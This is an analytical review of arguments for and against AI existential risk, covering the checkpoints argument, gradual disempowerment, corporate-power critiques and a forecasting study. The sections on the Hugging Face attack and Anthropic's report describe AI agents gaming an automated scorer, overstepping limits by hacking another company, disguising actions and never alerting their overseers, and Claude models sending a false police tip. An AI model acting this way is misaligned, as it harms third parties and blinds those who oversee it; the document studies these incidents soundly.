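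Arepo (2026), a blogger who says he isn't an expert but has spent a few hundred hours studying the technical work, makes a more sweeping objection in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. He argues that people have defined instrumental convergence too vaguely for it to predict much, and that its most reasonable interpretation predicts AI behavior badly. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Proponents should say in advance how much power a system would have to seek, and how much it would have to sacrifice its other aims to do so, before its behavior counts for or against the hypothesis.

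### Could people stop a dangerous system in time?

Even if a system did seek power, people might prevent it from getting enough. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn this idea, which they had found in books, interviews and opinion pieces, into a formal argument. They call it the Checkpoints for Intervention argument, and they take existential risk to mean mainly the risk of human extinction. It has three premises:

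1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent the danger or reduce it.

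Some critics conclude that people can keep a superintelligence from becoming an existential threat by making the right decisions along the way. Pinker wrote in a book that if someone imagines an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can tamper with, the solution is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that computers were wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023, he had come to see malicious use of AI as an existential risk. In a 2023 article for Noema, Blake Richards and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen.

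Swoboda and colleagues accept that human decisions matter, but they find a problem at every checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | What people could do | Swoboda and colleagues' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | Decide not to | They may not recognize the danger or agree to stop |
| Energy, chips and other resources | Keep control of the supply | The system could make money or manipulate people to get what it needs |
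| A fully automated economy | Keep people in essential jobs | It could exploit the economy that already exists |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Refuse it access | It could get access by hacking |
| Shutdown | Turn it off | It would expect this and prepare for it |

They think the first checkpoint is the most promising because it comes before the system exists. The later ones require people to outwit a system that plans and persuades better than they do. But using the first checkpoint depends on people seeing the danger coming, and new AI models have often had abilities that nobody predicted. It also depends on competitors agreeing to stop, which no leading company did when the Future of Life Institute called for a moratorium in 2023. Uuk works for the institute, but nobody disputes how the companies responded.

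The logic has another weakness. The conclusion is that people *can* prevent the catastrophe, while the critics need it to be likely that they *will*. Having many checkpoints helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system:

If they fail independently: (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3% chance that all of them fail

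Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that nobody recognizes the danger until it is too late, in which case none of the checkpoints works:

30% + 70% × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 32%

The extra checkpoints hardly matter in the second calculation because most of the risk comes from the shared cause. Anyone who relies on this argument should therefore explain how people would find out that a system was dangerous.

Richards and colleagues' point about dependence is a stronger argument against extinction than against disempowerment. A system that needed people to run power plants would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. It would also lose its reason to keep them alive once machines could do the work.

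Swoboda and colleagues assume a superintelligence when they object to the later checkpoints, but Carlsmith's APS systems may be much weaker. If AI improves gradually, people will meet systems that are good at some kinds of deception and bad at others, and many of these systems' attempts to gain power may fail in ways people can learn from. The checkpoints are much more useful against such systems.

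Grace's comparison with corporations suggests another reason for doubt. A large company can do far more than any one person, and its aims only partly match the public's. By the reasoning behind fears of an AI catastrophe, she says, corporations should already have caused one. Unlike an AI system, though, a company consists of people, who can refuse to take part, leak documents or quit. AI systems could remove that protection if they took over most of the work.

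### Pinker and Alexander on safety and doom

Pinker set out his view at length in late 2026, after arguing with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who had challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates a spectator sport. He agreed that the dangers of AI are real but called most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied in October, and Pinker responded in November with a long essay subtitled as an explanation of the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

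One of Pinker and Alexander's main disagreements is about intelligence. Pinker thinks that people who predict doom treat it as a single quantity that keeps growing until a machine knows everything. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of the human level. He adds that AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and predicting political events, even when developers haven't trained them for each skill.

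Alexander has the better record here. In 2022 he predicted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two, while Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments, so Pinker's point about experiments could still hold for medicine or engineering. There, the need to experiment would limit how quickly even a brilliant system could invent the tools for a takeover. Alexander gives reason to think superhuman AI is more likely, but he doesn't show what it could do to people who resisted it.

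*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped write. In its darker ending, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment, brings them great prosperity, and then kills almost everyone because they are in the way. Pinker remarks that 2027, which the scenario's writers had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. However, the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, so the start of 2027 does not test that prediction.

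The scholar Hollis Robbins summarized the exchange between Alexander and Pinker in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), a satire written in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. According to Robbins, both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, although Alexander would want a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI if alignment research failed. Pinker's safeguards include legal liability and payment for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Pinker also regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander answers that people will hand over the power themselves.

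Much of the Checkpoints argument doesn't apply to that answer, because it doesn't require a machine to break through human defenses. People might automate one job after another for good commercial reasons and find the change harder to reverse each year. Whether they would do this with power plants and chip factories depends at least as much on politics and economics as on how intelligent the machines are.

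Separating safety from doom is useful because someone can believe that AI systems will often do things their developers did not intend, and work hard to prevent it, without expecting humanity to lose control. In Carlsmith's terms, that person accepts some version of the third premise and rejects the fifth. But the two subjects are connected, since catastrophe in his argument starts as an ordinary safety failure that people don't correct. When a system misbehaves, it is fair to ask both how to fix it and how much worse the same behavior would be in a more capable system.

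### The Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised both questions. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what its agents had done. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other during a test, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

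Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents already had a way to get the answers to their test. Cotra had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators studied, an agent had disguised something it was doing, apparently as a small trial.

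These findings support the alignment difficulty premise, since OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems and hundreds of them worked on deceiving the scorer instead. The findings also fit a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company's systems as a means to a different goal. LeCun's explanation is that the agents did what they were asked and the containment was bad. This now looks incomplete, because bad containment explains how the agents got out but not why they used the opportunity.

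According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognized that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using its unauthorized access. Thorstad was right that AI systems can understand moral reasons, but in this case that understanding restrained the agents only a little.

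The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Cotra reports that agents pressed each other to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, and that several volunteered to end their runs early. An agent that valued its own survival above everything would not have done that. A defender of instrumental convergence can say that survival is only a means, and that these agents had found a better way to help the group succeed. That may be true, but if instrumental convergence is consistent both with agents preserving themselves and with agents ending their own runs, Arepo has a point that it rules out little.

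Cotra considers the attack far more severe than any earlier publicly known case of misalignment. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months before, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, and that it may be the last major warning people get. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as part of a pattern. In a post for the first anniversary of their book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that had been escaping OpenAI's controls since May, cheating on tasks and acquiring resources.

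Cotra's percentage is an impression that isn't based on any agreed scale. The agents had shown a high degree of coordination and willingness to deceive, but they had not shown that they could hold on to power while people were trying to take it away, which may be the hardest part of a takeover. Her stronger point is that an incident this serious came only months after much smaller ones.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, gives a more skeptical interpretation for the technology site Techdirt. He objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound human and hides the important issues, but he was worried that OpenAI agents in another incident had taken over an old wiki and posed as one of its administrators. His advice about language is sensible, since "rogue" suggests a rebellion and the agents were trying to get a good score. Even so, software that deceives its testers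 and breaks into other companies to improve its score is worrying.

The economist Joshua Gans had argued against slowing AI down until there was evidence of harm. He changed his mind after reading the investigators' report, concluding in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the evidence had arrived much faster than he had imagined.

### Anthropic's report and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic described less dramatic behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026. Its Claude models had taken actions on real websites, including US government ones, that the company had not intended. Usually a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet. In one case, Fortune reported that month, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia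 police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later complained that the incident had taken two months to detect and report.

This is also evidence that alignment is difficult and that the problem was not specific to OpenAI. It is weaker evidence of power-seeking, because an AI can get around an obstacle to finish a task without gaining lasting access or influence. Both incidents count against the most relaxed form of the Checkpoints argument, which holds that people can rely on noticing when something is wrong. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days without any of the agents telling OpenAI, and a false police tip went unnoticed for two months.

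Neither incident did anything close to a trillion dollars of damage, so the fourth premise is still a forecast. Evidence for the third premise has little effect on a critic who doubts the later ones. If the superforecasters raised their 58% for alignment difficulty to 100% and kept their other odds, the product would rise only from about 0.2% to about 0.4%. They might reasonably raise their 5% for disempowerment too, since the agents coordinated on a scale that surprised even an investigator, but neither incident shows how much they should raise it.

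To disempower humanity permanently, AI systems would have to keep their power while people used every means they had to take it back. The agents in these incidents ran on their developers' computers, and people could study their records and change or withdraw the models. People kept control of these systems, but that is only weak evidence that they would keep control of much more capable ones. The fifth premise would have stronger support if a system repeatedly regained access after people had revoked it, or kept itself running for months on computers that its developers could not find or switch off. If increasingly capable systems repeatedly failed to do these things in tests where they had a realistic chance of success, that would be evidence for the critics.

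## Is AI itself the main cause of the danger?

Some critics expect grave harm from AI but think people will be the main cause of that harm. They blame companies that cut corners, governments that want more power, or the few investors who own most of the technology. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, explained the Hugging Face attack this way. Speaking to The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, in October 2026, she blamed poor containment, as LeCun did, and added that OpenAI had trained its models to exploit security flaws. She thought it absurd to describe the attack as a super-powerful AI running out of control.

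This dispute is about which cause of a harm matters most. It is hard to settle because "the real cause" can mean what starts the harm, what the harm could not have happened without, or the point where people could best step in to prevent it, and these are often different.

### An attack on a power grid

Suppose criminals want to extort money from an electricity company. They don't know how to break into its systems, so they use an AI agent, which finds a way in. The company has connected its control computers to the internet to save money and removed the manual controls that would have let staff restore power. Millions of people lose electricity for weeks.

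The criminals started the blackout, but it also required the AI agent, the internet connection and the lack of manual controls. Since each was necessary, it makes little sense to ask which was most necessary.

Deciding where to intervene requires some numbers. Suppose that over ten years there is a 50% chance that criminals try this, a 40% chance that an AI gives them enough help, a 50% chance that they then reach the controls, and a 40% chance that staff can't restore power quickly:

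Chance of a long blackout = 50% × 40% × 50% × 40% = 4%

Halving any of these numbers would halve the risk, so the formula doesn't single out one cause. What matters is how far each number can fall at a reasonable cost. Better policing might lower the first to 40%. Stronger safeguards on the AI might lower the second only to 30%, because criminals could switch to another model. Putting back the manual controls might lower the last to 10%:

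Better policing: 40% × 40% × 50% × 40% = 3.2%

Safer AI: 50% × 30% × 50% × 40% = 3%

Manual controls: 50% × 40% × 50% × 10% = 1%

Under these assumptions, the manual controls help most, even though the lack of them is not what attacked the grid. Under other assumptions, safer AI could help more, since one developer's safeguards might protect many power grids, while manual controls protect only the company that installs them.

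Now suppose no criminals are involved, and an AI agent breaks into the electricity company by itself to get a better score on a test.

| Question | Criminals use the AI | The AI agent acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the harm? | The criminals' decision to attack | The agent's attempt to raise its score |
| What could it not have happened without? | The criminals, the AI's help, the exposed controls, no manual backup | The agent's willingness to break in, poor containment, the exposed controls, no manual backup |
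| Where could people best intervene? | Manual controls, on the numbers above | Manual controls or better containment |

Policing criminals would not help against a rogue AI, but manual controls would help against both. Someone who thinks rogue AI is a fantasy and someone who fears it could therefore agree to install these controls.

People also tend to call whatever seems new or unusual "the cause". A police officer who deals with extortion every week may blame the AI agent, while an engineer who works with AI agents every day may blame the exposed controls, though both could be right about every fact of the case.

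### Accident, misuse and structure

The terms researchers use can also make them focus on the immediate cause of a harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They objected that both labels draw attention to the last step in a causal chain, and so to remedies aimed at one person or one machine. They wanted analysts to consider structure as well, meaning the environment and incentives that shape people's decisions.

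Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking train schedules helped to start and widen the war by forcing governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended, and the harm didn't depend on anyone misusing them.

A more recent example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash a simple accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting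 the self-driving unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. If not, the structure probably matters more. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set off the slide. A more cautious engineer at Uber might have left the brake enabled, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

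AI can also change the incentives countries face. If AI improved data analysis enough for one country to find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country would have a reason to launch them early in a crisis, before they could be destroyed. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Dividing AI risk into accident and misuse leaves some cases unclear. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the post to mean that much of the existential risk might come from negligence, which falls between the two. Rohin Shah replied that people do assign blame for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX. He thought the word "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular was in the wrong.

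As Shah's remark shows, people who blame humans for the danger disagree among themselves. Gebru wants to hold particular companies responsible, whereas a purely structural explanation implies that other companies in the same position would have done much the same. Liability law can accommodate both views, because making one careless company pay also makes carelessness less profitable for its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that this is harder between countries, because no authority above them can enforce the rules.

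### Catastrophe without a takeover

A structural cause could lead to a series of harms that build on each other, as well as to a single crash or war. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual scenario "decisive". In that scenario, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper's alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

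She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people riot. Governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

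The cyberattack starts the final collapse, as the criminals started the blackout in the earlier example, but a healthier society would have survived the attack. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends different precautions for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she wants centralized control of advanced AI development, like the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she wants many regulators to each watch their own sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

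She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. This explains why a collapse might be global, but she still needs to explain why people could never rebuild, given that most economies recovered from the pandemic fairly quickly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why a slow loss of control might be permanent. It argues that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve people because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator depends on security forces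 that might refuse an order.

AI could remove that dependence. Companies would hand decisions to AI for the competitive reasons that Growiec and Prettner give, and a country that automates its army may feel safer than one that doesn't. Each choice makes sense to those making it. But once AI does most of the work, people have less money to spend and their strikes have less effect. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them.

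Trying to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. If governments tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people will rely on the state just as it stops needing them. They might stay rich but lose their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems can use both more profitably.

In this account, no AI system has to seek power, and every system could do exactly what its owner asks. A critic who thinks alignment is very unlikely to be difficult can therefore dismiss Carlsmith's argument and still worry about this one. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome. They suggest measuring how many decisions people still make, requiring human oversight of important ones, and taxing AI revenue. However, they expect most limits on AI's influence to be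 stopgaps unless countries adopt them together.

Their argument explains how the danger could arise but not how likely it is. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, although it was one before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work. People might also use their votes to protect their position while those votes still count. The argument also depends on AI that can replace people in almost every role, so anyone who doubts that companies can build such AI, or expects it to spread very slowly, has reason to doubt the conclusion too.

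*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption could be wrong, since AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and serious disorder might disrupt all of them. An interruption would give people more time in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, but in Kasirzadeh's it might come too late, because the damage would already be done.

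Whether AI is the main cause of gradual disempowerment depends on whether we are asking what drives it, what makes it possible, or where to intervene. Competition drives the process, but companies and states have competed for centuries without making people unnecessary, because nothing else could do people's work. AI would change that. The best place to intervene might be downstream of both competition and AI design. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the work there, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

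### The Argument from Human Frailty

Some critics conclude from the importance of human causes that AI takeover needs little study of its own. Swoboda and colleagues turn this idea into what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, as well as the failings of organizations. These can affect how people design AI, how they use it and how they regulate it. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

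1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those frailties.
4. If they can reduce the risk this way and already have reason to, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios.

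Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the first premise is true in every case. For example, several groups of researchers might each do careful, sensible work without knowing that their results would be dangerous in combination. A defender could answer that the groups' failure to talk to each other is also a frailty. But if every harmful outcome counts as a result of frailty, the premise is as true of any other technology as it is of AI.

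Even if the premise is true, a danger can have both human and AI causes. The takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear requires a human decision, since people decide to build every AI system, but it might also be impossible without a misaligned AI. Similarly, a house fire started by a dropped match still needs oxygen.

The second premise is also doubtful, because something can be necessary for a harm and still be a bad place to intervene. House fires need oxygen, but nobody prevents them by removing the oxygen from houses. Recklessness and self-interest may be nearly as hard to remove from an industry worth trillions of dollars. Swoboda and colleagues add that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about AI risk that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong, which suggests that human judgment may not be good enough for the task.

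They consider the final premise the most doubtful. Knowing which human failings matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. An engineer who has never considered that an AI system might deceive its testers will not design a test that catches the deception. The argument is right that better rules and more careful companies would prevent many serious harms, but it doesn't show that they would be enough.

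### The case against corporate power

The political critics make a narrower and stronger argument than those who blame human frailty in general. They can name particular companies and explain what those companies gain from being careless.

In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that AI executives describe faulty, unreliable products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She thinks this helps them avoid liability under existing law and leads to regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. Her first remedy is to end research funding's dependence on corporations and the military, as she told Satyanarayana (2026) in *Timnit Gebru*, a Scientific American interview.

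Gebru's concerns include very large harms. The Paper asked her about American media reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that officers had discovered the mistake just before they were to board it. She answered that everyone's life would be at risk if such an error started a war. She blamed companies that sell unreliable systems to be used in dangerous situations, and users who act on reports they haven't checked. She said the military should not use such systems in its decisions until someone has tested them thoroughly.

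AlgorithmWatch, which published Kayser-Bril's criticism of the AI industry, takes a different position on long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say the organization takes these risks seriously but objects to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They want to focus on imbalances of power between companies, governments and the people AI affects. They also describe their own route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and this leaves countries unable to deal with existential threats.

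Müller and Spielkamp call this route about as plausible as misalignment, and think researchers neglect it because it is harder to model. That may be true, but their chain also has several steps, and as with Carlsmith's, it is fair to ask how likely each one is. They criticize others for putting numbers on unprecedented events, yet "about as plausible" is also a comparison of probabilities, just a less precise one. They admit that their suggestion about neglected risks needs more research.

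The third critic, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, argues that political choices, not technical necessity, are pushing the world toward superintelligence. His December 2025 Noema essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a race in which every company says it must go faster because its competitors might be less careful. His best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main funder, offered to hire them and Altman. So Altman returned, and board members resigned.

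The OpenAI board's inability to remove Sam Altman is good evidence that a company's own safeguards can fail when they conflict with its investors' interests. But it does not show that AI systems are safe. It should worry anyone who thinks they aren't, because a board that could not remove Altman might also be unable to stop him from releasing a dangerous system.

### How bad incentives and bad systems combine

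In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They do this to find places to intervene, and they warn that the categories overlap. For example, competitive pressure can make misalignment worse by encouraging companies to release systems before testing them properly.

An invented example shows how much the combination can matter. Suppose one AI design has a 10% chance of a dangerous hidden fault and another has a 20% chance. A careful company would catch 90% of such faults before release, while a company in a hurry would catch only 60%. The chance of releasing a dangerous system is:

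Safer design, careful company: 10% × 10% = 1%

Riskier design, careful company: 20% × 10% = 2%

Safer design, hurried company: 10% × 40% = 4%

Riskier design, hurried company: 20% × 40% = 8%

The riskier design alone adds one percentage point and the hurry alone adds three, but together they add seven. The extra three points arise only when both problems are present, so there is no correct way to divide them between the AI and the company.

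Bad systems can also make the competition worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer. If they had succeeded without anyone noticing, OpenAI might have thought its models were better than they were, and competitors might have rushed to match the false score. Companies that test carefully could then lose customers to companies whose models score well by cheating.

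A change of ownership would solve only part of the problem. A publicly owned laboratory that trained AI systems with today's methods, but had no investors to satisfy, could take longer over its tests and publish the results. But if MIRI is right, tests can't reveal whether a powerful system has the right goals, no matter who owns the laboratory. Solving that problem would not remove the political critics' concern either, because a company whose AI reliably obeyed it could become even more powerful.

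### Why these critics are not deniers

None of these critics says that AI is harmless. O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Many people who fear a takeover want the same measures. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue both that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may kill everyone.

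Gebru comes closest to rejecting the danger altogether, since she calls existential risk fictional. She also still regards language models as "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns without understanding them. That view is hard to reconcile with the models' recent original work in mathematics. But a catastrophe caused by AI is still a forecast, and her arguments that OpenAI's test was badly isolated and that companies should be held liable don't depend on her view of how language models work.

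Some of Gebru's standards of evidence are reasonable and others are too strict. She distrusts METR's investigation of the attack because she says METR and Anthropic have received money from some of the same people, and she would prefer an audit by cybersecurity experts. They would be well qualified to judge OpenAI's containment, but perhaps less qualified to explain why the agents tried to deceive a scorer. She also refuses to believe anything former employees of these companies say until they publish their data for others to check, which they often can't do. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Rejecting all such testimony would therefore reward the secrecy that Gebru wants to end.

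Her explanation of the attack can at least be tested. If carelessness is the main cause, this kind of behavior should become rare at companies that isolate their systems properly and stop rewarding them for exploiting security flaws. If models still deceive their testers there, carelessness will explain much less of it. Anthropic's October report showed that a second company's models also worked around restrictions, but Anthropic is in the same race as OpenAI, so the report doesn't show which explanation is right.

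## How far apart are the sides on the size and timing of the risk?

Two people can agree that AI might cause a catastrophe, and even on what would cause it, yet their estimates of its likelihood can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The most thorough attempt to find out why is the Forecasting Research Institute's study of the skeptics who put the risk at 0.12% by 2100 and the worried experts who put it at 20%. The institute ran the study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

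### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the institute chose 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. In the institute's 2022 tournament, each of the skeptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the institute found some of them through Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Since the institute chose people because they disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far apart experts are in general.

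The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarize the other's views. The skeptics also read arguments for AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

The strict definition of existential catastrophe covered only human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Carlsmith's permanent loss of control would not count if most people survived and the economy kept running. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary mostly agreed with the concerned group but found the focus on extinction confusing, and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than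 some extremely bad outcome.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest individual forecasts at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
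| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate changed participants' estimates very little. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used, although some people on each side still thought the other had misunderstood them.

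The strict definition of existential catastrophe explains part of the gap. The concerned group's median is about 170 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but 32 times for the death of 60% of humanity. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, even for an AI that could kill billions. The medians also make the groups look more separate than they were. The most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4%) were closer to each other than to their own groups' medians.

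### Agreement about the next thousand years

The concerned group and the skeptics gave almost the same odds that someone would build powerful AI by 2100. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The groups also gave similar odds that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. For this question, severe harm meant human extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the whole period.

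Their dates for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world differ by 405 years. The skeptics expected powerful AI this century, so their median date implies a gap of at least 350 years between its arrival and that displacement. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still require people. Neither reason obviously explains so long a gap, and the institute lists it as a topic for further research. The question's wording may have added to the gap. The same reader asked whether the question covered a world where people defer to AI advisers who really serve their interests, which would not be a disaster.

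Nobody has a record of accuracy on questions like these. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from questions whose answers become known in less than two years, and one skeptic in the study called such long-range forecasts very unreliable. The year 2450 is probably best understood as "not for many generations".

With so little to check, the participants relied on different assumptions about how the world works. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans on most continents, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. The rarity of rapid change doesn't show whether AI will be an exception, and the comparison with extinctions leaves out that people design, train and test AI systems, whereas the mammals had no such role in shaping humans.

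### What would change their minds?

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was and what their risk estimate would be if that happened. The institute gave each question two scores. Value of information measures how much one person should expect the answer to change their estimate. Value of discrimination measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's estimates. Both scores account for how likely each answer is, so an alarming event that almost nobody expects gets a low score.

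The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a skeptic and a concerned participant whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
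| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| After a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| After a "no" | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a "yes" 15% likely and Yael thought it 31.5% likely, which the institute's method combines into about 22.2%. The gap they should expect once they know the answer is:

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is only about one point less than the current gap. On the institute's logarithmic score, the reduction is about 5%. Most of that reduction comes from the "no" answer, which would reassure Yael. A "yes" would widen the gap between the two in percentage points, because she would react much more strongly than he would.

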